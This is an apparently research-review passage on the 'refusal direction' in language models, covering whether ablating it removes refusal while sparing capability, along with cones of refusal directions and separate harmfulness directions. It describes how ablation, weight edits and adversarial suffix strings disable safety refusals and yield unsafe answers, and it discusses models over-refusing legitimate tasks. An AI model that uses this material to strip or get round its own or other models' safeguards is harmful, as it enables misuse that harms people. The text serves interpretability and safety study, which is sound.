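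Adding r to ordinary activations would test orthogonality more strongly than removing it, because the experimenter can increase a as far as necessary. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) did this in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, and the models began to refuse harmless requests. One Gemma model declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying yoga could be dangerous. Such a model would do badly on any benchmark, but that wouldn't show it had lost any knowledge. To measure Cr, one would have to ignore the refusal and check, for example, whether the scores of the four answer letters had changed relative to one another.

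### Normalisation and the output matrix

The algebra assumes that capability is a linear function of the activation. In most current transformers, a normalisation layer comes before each attention layer, each MLP and the output matrix that scores the next token. Leaving aside constants and learned weights, the normalisation layer divides the activation by its length, so each coordinate of the result depends on every coordinate of the activation.

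In the example with r = (0, 0, 1), h = (2, 1, 5) has length √30, so normalisation turns the output (2, 1) into about (0.37, 0.18). Ablation reduces the length to √5, which makes the output about (0.89, 0.45). The output more than doubles even though Cr is zero. If the two numbers are the scores of two possible tokens, the more likely token stays the same, but its probability rises from 55% to 61%.

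Menary, Kaski and Freitas (2024) prove in *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* that attention can read separate subspaces independently after normalisation only if the subspaces are orthogonal and the activation's component in each has a constant length. When they artificially changed these lengths by up to about 10% in models trained to do addition, attention switched to a different token about 1% of the time.

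A single ablation of the refusal direction should usually have a small effect. Removing the direction shortens the activation, which scales up everything else by about 6% at a cosine of 0.34 and by 0.06% at a cosine of 0.035.

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) show in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* that some neurons rely heavily on normalisation. In GPT-2 Small, the output matrix has singular values of almost zero for about a dozen of the residual stream's 768 directions, which form an effective null space. Certain neurons in the last MLP have unusually large output weights but write almost entirely into this space. When such an "entropy neuron" increases the length of the activation, normalisation divides by a larger number and all the scores move closer together. The model becomes less confident but rarely changes its top choice.

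To test this, Stolfo and colleagues set neurons to their average values and measured how much the prediction loss changed, both with normal normalisation and with its scale fixed. Fixing the scale made a substantial difference for six entropy neurons, in some cases removing most of the effect, but no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons. They found similar neurons in several other models, including LLaMA2 7B. In GPT-2 Small, limiting one of these neurons on repeated text reduced the uncertainty of the predictions by up to 70%. A benchmark that scores only the model's top answer would not detect most of these effects.

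Approximate null spaces have a further problem, because even small changes in the scores can matter a lot. After "She poured the milk into the", a model may give "cup" and "glass" nearly equal scores, so a slight change can reverse which one scores higher. Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, altered the final activations of ten models along the 5% of directions that the output matrix amplifies least. These changes moved the scores less than random changes of the same length did, but on average they altered the predicted probabilities several times as much.

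Xu's 5% is a wider band than the one Stolfo and colleagues studied, so the two findings needn't conflict. But anyone looking for directions that capability doesn't use should measure the effect on predictions instead of assuming that a direction with a small singular value is safe to remove. An average can also obscure damage concentrated in a few documents. In Xu's experiments, a tenth of the documents accounted for most of the extra loss.

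### A readout that changes

The argument assumes that C is the same matrix for every prompt, but a transformer's response to a direction depends on the prompt, because attention patterns and active neurons differ. Suppose the first capability output is the first coordinate plus half the third on some prompts, and the first coordinate minus half the third on equally many others. On average, the third coordinate has no effect. Yet if its value is 5, removing it changes the output by 2.5 on every prompt, downwards on half and upwards on the rest. Young's theory deals with such averages, and Young notes that it doesn't cover worst-case inputs such as adversarial prompts.

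Further training also changes C. A direction that has no effect on capability today may affect it after fine-tuning, and *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues that the directions safety depends on can themselves shift during fine-tuning. A finding that Cr = 0 in a released model therefore applies only to its present weights. It's a reason to expect that removing refusal from that model would do little damage to its capability, but not that later training would preserve refusal.

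### Later layers and later tokens

Even if C maps r to zero at one layer, a later layer may turn r into something that C doesn't map to zero. Suppose the next layer adds half the third coordinate to the first. It turns (2, 1, 5) into (4.5, 1, 5), and the output is (4.5, 1). If r = (0, 0, 1) is removed beforehand, the next layer receives (2, 1, 0) and the output is (2, 1). If J is the linear map whose result this layer adds to the activation, ablation is harmless only when both Cr and CJr are zero, and more layers add more such conditions. These conditions resemble the requirement in motor cortex that a pattern have no effect on movement at any later time.

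Attention reads the residual stream through its own matrices, which can respond to directions that have almost no effect through the output matrix. *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* (2026) describes an example that Cancedda found in 2024. The activation at the first token of a text lies almost entirely in the 5% of directions with the smallest singular values. Attention heads can therefore use it as a "sink", a default place to direct attention, without distorting the model's predictions. *Which the Eye Fears* (2026) accounts for such differences between matrices by calculating a separate approximate null space for each one it examines.

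Intermediate computation seems to rely heavily on directions that have little to do with the next token. In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) trained nine small 12-layer transformers and analysed the five that trained successfully. At every layer, the output of attention was at 75° to 96° to the model's final scores. Angles near 90° are weak evidence by themselves in such a large space, but Oskin also rotated the vectors that attention passes between tokens by 10° towards the final prediction. This did 64 times as much damage as a random rotation of the same size. When Oskin stopped attention from mixing information across tokens, the two rotations did almost equal damage. This is probably because attention averages information from many tokens, and keeping that information away from the prediction prevents the averaging from blurring it.

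In a different experiment, Oskin trained models to keep every layer close to the final prediction. The effective number of dimensions they used for intermediate computation fell from about 25 to 14, but their perplexity (a measure of how well they predict text) and their scores on two language benchmarks stayed within the normal range. A large internal change can therefore happen without showing up in benchmark scores.

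*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026) studied 18 larger models, with 7 to 120 billion parameters. On prompts with one-word answers, fewer than 20 effective dimensions held most of the variation relevant to the next token. Disrupting the most variable of these directions changed the text immediately, while disrupting the next most variable group took several tokens to have an effect. The thousands of remaining dimensions had little alignment with the next token, but the models needed them at every step. So a test of how much a removal damages a model has to let the model write long answers, since a check on the next token could miss the damage.

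### Which inputs to test

If Cr isn't zero, the formula −(Cr)(r·h) implies that ablating r should reduce capability most where r·h is greatest, which is on harmful requests. In Llama-3.1-8B, the cosine between r and h was about ten times as high for the harmful reference prompts as for multiple-choice questions. For activations of equal length and the same C, ablation would therefore shift the capability output about ten times as far on the harmful prompts.

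A model might therefore do as well as before on mathematics and general knowledge but give worse answers to the harmful questions it used to refuse. Such a loss would affect the risk of removing refusal, because an attacker wants competent answers to those questions. The loss is hard to measure, since the original model's refusals leave no answers to compare with. Multiple-choice tests of hazardous knowledge don't solve this problem, because the refusal direction is barely active in that format.

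### Where the comparison with the brain breaks down

In both motor cortex and transformers, a large pattern of activity can have no effect on a given readout. But refusing and answering are more like two different movements than like preparing a movement and making it. Preparatory activity is output-null because it does not move the arm, whereas the refusal direction changes the words the model writes. The refusal direction is therefore output-potent for the model as a whole, and could be null only for a narrower readout that measures capability.

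The null spaces also differ in size. Motor cortex has far more neurons than it has muscles to control, so a linear map from one to the other must have a large null space. GPT-2 Small's output matrix turns 768 numbers into 50,257 scores, and a map into a larger space doesn't have to have a null space. Training produced a null space with only about a dozen directions.

Cortical null activity also serves a necessary function, which suggests that removing activity from a null space can do harm. Its closest counterpart in a transformer is probably the intermediate computation that Oskin and Guda describe. If capability depends on r at a later layer or token, removing r will reduce capability even though the readout at the present layer doesn't respond to r.

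Researchers have a great advantage with a language model because they know every weight and can intervene anywhere. But C is not one of the model's weight matrices, so they have to estimate it, for example by fitting a regression or, as in Young's theory, by calculating how a capability score changes with the activation. As in motor cortex, a regression can wrongly put r in the null space only because the inputs used for the fit hardly vary along r.

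## Does removing one direction end refusal and spare capability?

Researchers can remove the refusal direction from a running model and test its remaining capabilities, without having to estimate a capability readout. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues did this with 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma and Llama families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The models mostly stopped refusing, and their scores on most standard benchmarks barely changed. Later work on whether refusal is separable from capability usually starts from this result.

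### The original experiments

Arditi and colleagues computed the difference between the mean activations for harmful and harmless requests at each layer and token position, and selected one of these vectors, r, for each model. They removed the activations' component along r at every layer and token while the model responded to 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set. The unmodified models refused nearly all the requests. With the component removed, they refused far fewer and gave unsafe answers.

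In the reverse experiment, which used 100 instructions, adding r only at the layer it came from made models refuse harmless requests. So r is both needed for refusal and enough to cause it.

An experiment on Qwen 1.8B suggests that a prompt alone can also stop a model from refusing by suppressing r. Arditi and colleagues took a nonsense string that stops the model from refusing and added it to the end of 128 harmful requests. The activations' alignment with r fell to about the level of harmless requests, whereas a random string of the same length left it high. The attention heads that contribute most to r also shifted their attention from the request to the string. The experiment tested only one such string on one model.

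Arditi and colleagues searched the answers for stock refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" and also ran a separate classifier for harmful content. The two methods can disagree about the same answer. When asked for a bomb-making tutorial, the modified Gemma 7B offered a recipe based on baking soda and citric acid, which the phrase search counted as compliance and the classifier labelled safe. A model can therefore stop refusing without giving competent help.

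To test capability, they built the ablation into the weights, which is mathematically the same intervention. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, GSM8K consists of school-level mathematics problems, and TruthfulQA asks questions that people often get wrong because of a common misconception. These are the scores for the largest model of each family, before and after ablation:

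| Model | MMLU | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 51.7 → 51.8 (+0.1) | 32.0 → 31.3 (−0.7) | 47.1 → 44.7 (−2.4) |
| Yi 34B | 74.9 → 73.5 (−1.4) | 65.0 → 65.5 (+0.5) | 55.4 → 51.9 (−3.5) |
| Llama-2 70B | 63.0 → 63.1 (+0.1) | 53.0 → 54.5 (+1.5) | 52.8 → 51.8 (−1.0) |
| Llama-3 70B | 79.9 → 79.8 (−0.1) | 91.2 → 90.8 (−0.4) | 61.8 → 59.5 (−2.3) |
| Qwen 72B | 77.2 → 76.5 (−0.7) | 75.5 → 76.3 (+0.8) | 56.4 → 55.0 (−1.4) |

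Excluding TruthfulQA, most of the changes in all 13 models were too small to distinguish from noise. The clearest exception was Qwen 7B, which lost 2.0 points on MMLU and 6.3 points, about an eighth of its score, on GSM8K. Yi 34B also had small but statistically significant losses on MMLU and on a test of common-sense reasoning.

How researchers choose r helps explain why removing it does so little damage. Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, describe a selection step that rules out candidates that change the model's predictions by more than a set amount. Wollschläger and colleagues found that for many models, especially in the Qwen 2.5 family, most candidate directions had side effects above the limit. The benchmark results therefore show that researchers can often find a direction whose removal ends refusal with little loss of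 capability, but removing a typical difference between harmful and harmless activations may do much more damage. Arditi and colleagues describe their work as closer to an existence proof than to a careful study of how best to find the direction.

### Why TruthfulQA scores fell

TruthfulQA scores fell by 1.0 to 5.9 points in all 13 models after the refusal direction was removed. This would be damage to capability if the models had lost knowledge. But they may instead have lost caution learned in safety training, since many TruthfulQA questions concern conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation.

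In one example, Arditi and colleagues asked Llama-3 8B why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships. The original model's answer rejected the premise and said there was no conclusive evidence for it. The ablated model's answer also mentioned the lack of definitive proof, but then suggested reasons for a cover-up, such as national security and fear of panic. The model apparently retained the relevant fact but became more likely to go along with the question.

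Other kinds of refusal may depend on the same direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) built a direction from prompts covering 11 categories of refusal, and found that ablating it suppressed refusal broadly. If rejecting a false premise also depends on this direction, removing r would lower TruthfulQA scores without erasing any facts. These experiments don't test this directly, but a follow-up could check whether the losses are concentrated in questions with loaded premises.

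Some of the fall in TruthfulQA scores comes from the choice of direction. Wollschläger and colleagues used gradient descent to find a direction that controls refusal while changing the model's answers to harmless requests as little as possible. In Gemma 2 9B, ablating the usual difference-of-means direction lowered the score from 61.1 to 52.8, compared with 56.7 for the optimised direction. Across seven models, the optimised direction reduced the loss by 40% on average, so a good part of the usual loss can be avoided while still ending refusal.

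Even so, the optimised direction lowered every model's TruthfulQA score by between 1.8 and 4.4 points. Arditi and colleagues point out that fine-tuning a model to remove its safeguards, a quite different method, also lowers TruthfulQA scores. The remaining loss is therefore probably connected with losing refusal itself. Whether it is a loss of capability depends on whether resisting a misleading question counts as a capability or as a behaviour taught by safety training.

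### Safe behaviour without the direction

Removing r didn't make every model comply. Arditi and colleagues also tested the ablated models on HarmBench, a set of 159 harmful requests with its own classifier for successful answers. Its procedure includes each model's default system prompt, the instructions a developer puts before the conversation. Llama-2's default prompt tells it to be safe and to avoid harmful, unethical or illegal content, while Qwen's says only that the model is a helpful assistant.

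With its default prompt, the ablated Llama-2 70B complied with 4.4% of the requests, compared with 62.9% without the prompt. The two smaller Llama-2 models showed the same pattern. The ablated Qwen 72B complied with 78.0% with its prompt and 79.2% without it.

Llama-2's prompt contains safety instructions and Qwen's doesn't, but this doesn't fully explain the difference between the two families. When Arditi and colleagues gave Llama-2's prompt to two ablated Qwen models, compliance fell only from 79.2% to 75.5% in the 7B model and from 84.3% to 78.0% in the 14B model. They then tried 12 system prompts on the 7B model from each family. Compliance averaged 30.0% in Llama-2, with a standard deviation of 23.3 points across the prompts, and 76.7% in Qwen, with a standard deviation of 5.9 points.

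Llama-2 therefore seems to respond more strongly to system prompts in general. On this account, the ablated model avoids harmful answers by following its system prompt, which it can still do after ablation. Some of the effect could also come from refusal using directions other than r, which remain after r is ablated.

This offers little protection against someone who has the weights, because that person can also leave out the system prompt. It does matter for interpreting the experiment, because ablating r removes a particular way of producing refusals, and a model can still behave safely by other means.

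### Newer and larger models

*Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (2026) reports a related experiment on eight Llama and Qwen models with up to 72 billion parameters. The experiment suppressed selected neurons, 0.1% of MLP activations, instead of removing a direction. The refusal rate on 100 harmful requests fell from 86% to 18% in Llama 3.1 70B and from 78% to 8% in Qwen 2.5 72B. Results for smaller models varied widely. The rate fell from 87% to 2% in Qwen 2.5 7B, but only from 90% to 58% in Qwen 2.5 3B.

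The modified models wrote coherent answers, but as with the baking-soda recipe, fewer refusals didn't bring an equal rise in harmful help. On a separate scale from refusal to full compliance, scores rose by an average of 6% for the Llama models and 31% for the Qwen models.

Epifantsev and colleagues found that the same ablation barely changed Llama-3.1-8B's multiple-choice answers but made the model less likely to refuse open-ended questions about hazardous subjects. This fits the 2024 results, though multiple choice is a weak test of whether the ablation spared capability.

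Reasoning models are a harder test because they write out a chain of thought before they answer. The decision to refuse can occur at any point in that chain, and an early error can ruin the rest of a long solution. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) studied four reasoning models in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*. Two were small models trained on the outputs of the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1. Qwen3-8B also learned from a larger model, while OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B was explicitly trained to reason about safety policies.

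Yamaguchi and colleagues calculated two refusal directions for each model, one from the last tokens of the prompt and the other from all the tokens in the chain of thought. They sampled multiple answers to each of 487 prompts, some clearly harmful and some borderline, and scored compliance from 0 to 1. The table gives the share of results they classed as refusals (an average score below 0.4).

| Model | Before ablation | After ablating the end-of-prompt direction | After ablating the chain-of-thought direction |
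|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 93.4% | 7.0% | 3.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.0% | 8.5% | 7.5% |
| Llama 8B trained on DeepSeek-R1 outputs | 38.7% | 10.1% | 0.4% |
| Qwen 7B trained on DeepSeek-R1 outputs | 29.8% | 4.1% | 3.9% |

The cut-off of 0.4 hides many partial failures, even though these falls look as large as those in ordinary chat models. On the 24 prompts that all four original models always refused, ablating the chain-of-thought direction gave average compliance scores of 0.89 and 0.71 in the two DeepSeek models and only about 0.5 in the other two. Individual scores varied so much that an average of 0.5 must include many answers that complied fully and many that didn't comply at all.

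The capability results differ more clearly from those of 2024. Yamaguchi and colleagues tested four models on AIME 2025 (competition mathematics), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and BBEH Mini (a set of difficult reasoning tasks). The ablated model did worse than the original in ten of the 12 comparisons. The typical loss was 5% to 30% of the original score, so a model that had solved half the problems would solve between 35% and 47.5% after ablation.

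Some ablated models also failed to finish their answers. When Yamaguchi and colleagues removed the end-of-prompt direction from GPT-OSS-20B, the share of incomplete answers to the 24 prompts rose from 2.4% to 39.9%, and some chains of thought looped endlessly or turned into gibberish. The share was only 4.1% when they removed the chain-of-thought direction, which they used for the capability tests, so the benchmark losses don't seem to come mainly from such breakdowns.

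Reasoning models may depend more on r. But the tests were also harder than those of 2024, and the answers were much longer, which would give small disturbances more time to build up. The direction also differed, because it was averaged over a whole chain of thought. Such an average can include anything that distinguishes reasoning towards a refusal from reasoning towards an answer, and its cosine with the end-of-prompt direction was generally low. Giving the same tests to reasoning and non-reasoning models, and removing both directions from each, could separate these explanations. AIME has only 30 problems, so some individual losses may be noise, but noise alone is unlikely to lower ten of the 12 scores.

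The 2024 finding about refusal still holds, at least in large part, for newer models, but it is not safe to assume that the finding about capability holds for reasoning models on hard problems. The largest models in any of these experiments have 72 billion parameters, about a ninth as many as DeepSeek-R1.

### Behaviour that benchmarks don't measure

A model can keep its benchmark scores and still behave differently on tasks unrelated to refusal. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, tested this with stock market predictions. ("Abliteration" is an informal name for building the ablation into a model's weights.) Original and modified versions of Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 30B acted as a research director and predicted each week, for 18 weeks, whether each of 60 Warsaw stocks would rise or fall. Every version received the same analysts' briefs, and the original models never refused.

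The modified Gemma predicted a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original, and the modified Qwen 7.4 points more often. Fafuła had preregistered this hypothesis. In a less formal analysis, both modified models used fewer words expressing uncertainty when they criticised their own predictions. Their stated confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell very slightly in Gemma and rose by 0.109 in Qwen.

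The modified Qwen followed the formatting instructions exactly as well as the original, so a general loss of competence doesn't explain these shifts. None of the versions showed any skill at predicting the market, so the modified models hadn't become better forecasters either. But the experiment didn't test removing a random direction, so the optimism might come from losing r in particular or from any weight edit of similar size.

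Nguyen and colleagues included a random-direction control when they tested whether models can distinguish forced answers from their own. They began a harmful answer with words the model hadn't chosen, let the model continue, and then asked whether it had intended the answer. Qwen3-14B labelled 12.7% of these forced answers as intended, compared with about 87% of its unforced ones. In six models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, ablating the refusal direction reduced this kind of gap to nearly zero. Ablating a random direction also reduced it in most cases, so some of the effect probably comes from disturbing the model in general. The rest is consistent with models disowning forced answers partly because they detect content they would refuse to write. The reasons the models gave mostly mentioned safety or refusal, which fits this explanation.

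Ablating the refusal direction can improve performance. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers added a vector for a concept such as "bread" to a model's activations and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. After refusal ablation, Gemma 3 27B's detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and its false alarm rate rose from 0% to 7.3%. The proposed explanation is that safety training also teaches models to deny having thoughts or internal states, and that refusal ablation weakens this denial. Training models to affirm such states had a similar effect.

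But the ablated Gemma became incoherent when the researchers injected concepts at higher strengths, including the strength that had worked best in the original model. Ablation may therefore make a model less robust to other disturbances, and a benchmark run under normal conditions wouldn't show this.

### Removing r and subtracting r

These experiments strongly support half of the intervention claim, that changing one direction greatly alters refusal. The other half, that the change leaves all other behaviour alone, holds only approximately, and mainly on short tests of knowledge and school mathematics. The stricter version from Guerner and colleagues, in which the subspace contains nothing except the concept, fits the evidence even less well, because the same ablation also affects answers about conspiracies and reports of injected thoughts.

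The evidence for the right-angle claim is weaker than the benchmark table might suggest. Arditi and colleagues also tried subtracting the whole vector r from the activations at one layer, whatever the input. Unlike ablation, this moves every activation by the full distance between the mean activations for harmful and harmless prompts. If capability didn't depend on r, neither ablation nor subtraction should reduce it. As a test, subtracting r has an advantage over adding it, because subtraction doesn't make the model refuse.

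They measured the effect by prediction loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability a model gives the correct next token. On ordinary web text, ablation changed the loss by less than 0.03 in every model, but subtraction raised it in all 13, by 0.04 to 0.34. A rise of 0.34 means that the correct token typically becomes about 29% less likely. Large movements along r do affect ordinary prediction, so ablation does little damage at least partly because it moves ordinary activations so little. This confirms that its small effect is weak evidence that r is at a right angle to the directions capability uses. The result doesn't prove that r has any special overlap with capability, because a random vector of the same length might do similar damage by pushing activations outside their usual range.

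The experiments provide little evidence about the decoding claim, because r is by construction a direction along which the average harmful and harmless activations differ. They also don't settle the weights claim. One can build the ablation into the weights by changing every matrix that writes to the residual stream so that none can write along r, but this blocks a signal that refusal needs, regardless of where in the network safety training made its changes.

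## Is refusal one direction or several?

Removing one direction ends most refusals, but refusal may still depend on several directions and fail when any one of them is removed. Arditi and colleagues' method could produce only one direction for each layer and token position, because subtracting one average from another gives a single vector. Looking for more directions requires a different method.

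### Searching for a cone of directions

Wollschläger and colleagues find their optimised directions by starting with a random vector and adjusting it while the model's weights stay fixed. Removing the vector should end refusals with few side effects, and adding it at one layer should make the model refuse harmless requests.

The same method can search for a region of directions, which Wollschläger and colleagues call a concept cone. It contains every combination of a few orthogonal basis vectors with coefficients of zero or more. With two basis vectors, b₁ and b₂, the cone is a quarter of a plane. It includes b₁ + b₂ and 3b₁ + b₂ but not b₁ − b₂, because subtracting b₂ pushes the model towards complying and could cancel the effect of b₁. A cone is therefore a weaker finding than a refusal subspace, which would also have to include b₁ − b₂. Good basis vectors don't guarantee that the directions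 between them work, so the search also tests random directions from inside the cone.

Wollschläger and colleagues sampled 256 directions from each finished cone and removed them one at a time. They found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. The limit of five is approximate, because the share of sampled directions with little effect on refusal grew gradually as they added dimensions. It grew faster in small Qwen models than in large ones. In Gemma 2 2B, performance fell markedly beyond four dimensions.

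They suggest that larger models support larger cones because their residual streams are wider, with 5,120 dimensions in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and 1,536 in the 1.5-billion one. But even 1,536 dimensions can hold far more than five orthogonal directions, so lack of space can't be the whole explanation.

### Orthogonal directions can interact

The basis vectors of a cone are orthogonal, but they may still act through the same mechanism. Suppose an activation is (3, 4, 12), where the first coordinate lies along a direction r, the second lies along v, and the third holds everything else. The next layer adds half of the second coordinate to the first, giving (5, 4, 12), which has a cosine of 0.37 with r. If we remove v before that layer, it receives (3, 0, 12) and adds nothing, so the cosine with r is 0.24. Removing v has weakened r in a later layer even though the two are orthogonal.

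Real models behave similarly. Wollschläger and colleagues optimised a refusal direction to be orthogonal to the usual difference-of-means direction. They measured the cosine between each direction and the last token's activation at every layer, using 128 harmful requests. Removing either direction reduced the other's cosine in later layers.

They therefore define a stricter condition, representational independence, which two directions meet if removing either one leaves the other's cosine with the activation unchanged at every layer. Exact equality is hardly ever possible, because removing a direction shortens the activation and so slightly raises its cosines with other directions. The search therefore penalises changes in the cosines rather than requiring exact equality. In Gemma 2 2B, it found a pair of directions that barely affected each other.

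The search also found other directions, each approximately independent of the difference-of-means direction and of those found before it. Removing any of them ended refusals much more often than removing a random direction, though the later ones had weaker effects. In Gemma 2 2B, removing several together had a larger effect than removing one, and removing four or more had a larger effect than removing the difference-of-means direction. Removing several difference-of-means directions from different layers brought no such improvement.

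An optimised vector might interfere with refusal in a way that no prompt would. To test this, Wollschläger and colleagues looked for prompts that suppress the first independent direction. They found some, and with them the model answered 36% of the harmful requests, about as many as when they removed the direction itself.

Wollschläger and colleagues conclude that several mechanisms produce refusal. Their results show several ways to switch refusal off, but the effects would also add up if each direction partly weakened the same mechanism. The search penalised interactions only at the last token, so the directions might still interact elsewhere. It also used the same target answers throughout, which they acknowledge may have kept it from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

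### What the directions have in common

In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured what safety training adds. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests presented in disguises such as fiction and role-play. They then fitted a linear map from the model's activations before training to those after it, and used singular value decomposition to split the change into components.

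With supervised fine-tuning, one component accounted for the change in each of the first ten layers. The number of components needed peaked around layer 20 and fell back to one in the final layer. With direct preference optimisation, the number kept rising through the final layer.

In later layers, the largest component predicted refusal about as well as the usual refusal direction. Removing it at layer 25 stopped the trained model from refusing at all. The smaller components responded to features of the disguises. Words such as "imagine" and "fictional" activated one component at layer 14, which tended to weaken the largest component at layer 25. Mentions of ChatGPT, which are common in role-play prompts, activated another component that tended to strengthen the largest one. When Pan and colleagues removed a component tied to one type of disguise, the model stopped refusing requests disguised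 that way but still refused others.

This suggests that several features contribute to one dominant direction. But the model could already refuse plain requests before this training, and the training data deliberately included requests disguised in many ways. The variety of smaller components may therefore partly reflect the data.

Models also refuse for different reasons. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* calculated a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal, including hate speech, requests for professional advice, incomplete questions and tasks the model can't perform. The cosine between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6 in Gemma 2 9B, and some pairs were almost orthogonal. Yet adding any of the 11 to Gemma's activations made it refuse at least 92% of harmful prompts and at least 93% of harmless ones, up from 50% of each.

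The directions mainly changed how the model refused. The one for requests that treat the model as a person produced refusals emphasizing that it wasn't human, while the one for incomplete questions produced short expressions of confusion. The refusal rates were similar partly because the model refused nearly everything, which left little room for them to differ. In Qwen-7B, the direction for incomplete questions didn't raise the refusal rate.

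Removing the directions revealed larger differences. In each of the three models, for most of the 11 directions, removing that direction alone ended fewer than a quarter of refusals on a shared set of harmful prompts. Removing a direction calculated from a mixture of all the categories ended 70% to 87% of them.

Geometry helps explain this. If 11 unit vectors all have cosines of 0.5 with one another, each has a cosine of 0.74 with their average, so about 55% of its squared length lies along one shared direction. Averaging over varied prompts preserves the shared part and shrinks the parts specific to each category. This may be why Arditi and colleagues' direction works so widely.

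The paper found more evidence of a shared part by using sparse autoencoders, separate networks that describe each activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. Some refusal features recurred across categories, while many others appeared in only one or a few. Combinations of the refusal features reproduced the 11 original directions with cosine similarities of about 0.85 to 0.97.

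Mistaken refusals fit a single direction less well. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* studied cases in which Llama-3.1-8B refused a legitimate task because of its content, such as classifying the sentiment of an alarming sentence. The average direction for these refusals had a cosine of only 0.41 with the ordinary refusal direction at layer 17. This direction also varied with the task, and these refusals took more dimensions to describe. Removing the ordinary direction reduced correct refusals more than mistaken ones. Adjusting the activations separately for each task eliminated the mistaken refusals and did less damage to the correct ones. Removing one direction to fix over-refusal may therefore eliminate mostly correct refusals, though the study covers only one model.

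### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

A model must detect that a request is harmful before it can refuse for that reason. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* looks for detection and refusal at different tokens. Chat templates add a few formatting tokens after the user's last word. Leaving these out makes a model refuse harmful requests much less often, which suggests that the model computes refusal partly at those tokens.

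The paper compared activations at the last token of the request with those at the last token of the template, using Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2. The most informative cases are the model's mistakes. When the model answered a harmful request, the activations resembled those for other harmful requests at the end of the request, but those for answered harmless requests at the end of the template. Harmless requests that it refused showed the opposite pattern.

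Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone can't distinguish the two. The paper therefore followed each request with a question about whether the request could cause harm, and told the model to reply "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. Adding the harmfulness direction to a harmless request changed the reply from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". If the refusal direction simply encoded harmfulness, adding it should have changed the reply too.

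*Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) reports a similar result for reasoning models. When asked to classify a harmful request, a model steered away from compliance responded that it couldn't assist, while a model steered away from perceived harmfulness classified the request as safe.

The refusal direction may also track danger poorly because a difference between two averages captures everything that differs between the two sets of text, including grammar. In informal tests on models of up to 8 billion parameters, a direction calculated from pairs of refusing and complying phrases, such as "I can't" and "Of course", responded much more to whether a sentence was an instruction or a statement than to whether it concerned a bomb or a candle. This direction came from short phrases instead of whole requests, so the result may not apply to the usual refusal direction, but it is a good reason to match the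 grammar of harmful and harmless prompts when calculating one. Differences in vocabulary may cause a similar problem. The classifiers in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* could distinguish mistaken refusals from correct ones at the first layer, probably partly because the prompts used different words.

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing without Acting*, separate recognition from refusal by switching off the attention heads most important for refusal. Let D be the usual difference between activations on harmful and harmless prompts, and D₀ the same difference with those heads off. The recognition direction is roughly D₀, because the model should still recognise harm without those heads. The refusal direction is roughly D − D₀, which is what the heads add. The cosine between the two directions was about −0.9 in early layers and close to that of random vectors in deep layers.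 Wu and colleagues interpret this as a reflex in early layers that later splits into two signals.

The geometry is weak evidence for this. The formula for the refusal direction subtracts the recognition direction, which by itself can make the cosine negative. If D and D₀ were unrelated vectors of equal length, the cosine would be −0.71. In deep layers the cosine is near zero, but we would expect that of almost any two features.

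Wu and colleagues' behavioural tests are more useful, but the results differ between models. When they added the recognition direction to 100 ambiguous prompts, Llama 3.1 8B interpreted 42 of them in a harmful sense, Mistral 7B 74 and Qwen2.5 7B 96. Llama refused only 9.5% of the prompts it interpreted this way, while the other two refused more than 93%. So recognition without refusal was clear only in Llama. Even in Llama, the direction may represent harmful subject matter more than a judgement about it, because adding it also turned innocent stories dark.

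Recognising harm may itself involve several directions. *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction* (Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues, 2026) finds that one direction at a well-chosen layer can distinguish safe from unsafe text in many domains and languages. But *harmfulness directions in olmo* tracked the directions for categories of harm through the training of Olmo 3 7B, and found that they shared a structured space but never merged into one. *Death by a Thousand Directions* (2025) also finds a subspace of harmful concepts, and reports that steering along its dominant direction nearly eliminates harmful output with little loss of usefulness. A dominant direction in a shared subspace could explain all three results.

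### Safety features and the language of the prompt

A model should be able to answer in the user's language, so language provides a direct test of whether safety shares directions with a capability. In *When Safety Speaks a Language*, Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026) used sparse autoencoders to study every layer of three models in eight languages. In each layer, they picked the five features most predictive of a harmful answer and the five most predictive of the prompt's language. They took each harm feature's highest cosine similarity with any of the language features and averaged these values. Random vectors in 4,096 dimensions would score about 0.02.

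In the early layers, the scores for safety-related features already ranged from 0.09 to 0.27, although none of these features predicted much about the answer. The table shows how the scores for harm features changed with depth, in standard deviations from each model's average.

| Model | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers | Cosine score in late layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.53 | −0.01 | +0.60 | 0.296 |
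| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.59 | +0.12 | +0.54 | 0.345 |
| Gemma-2-9B | +0.23 | +0.32 | −0.55 | 0.077 to 0.129 |

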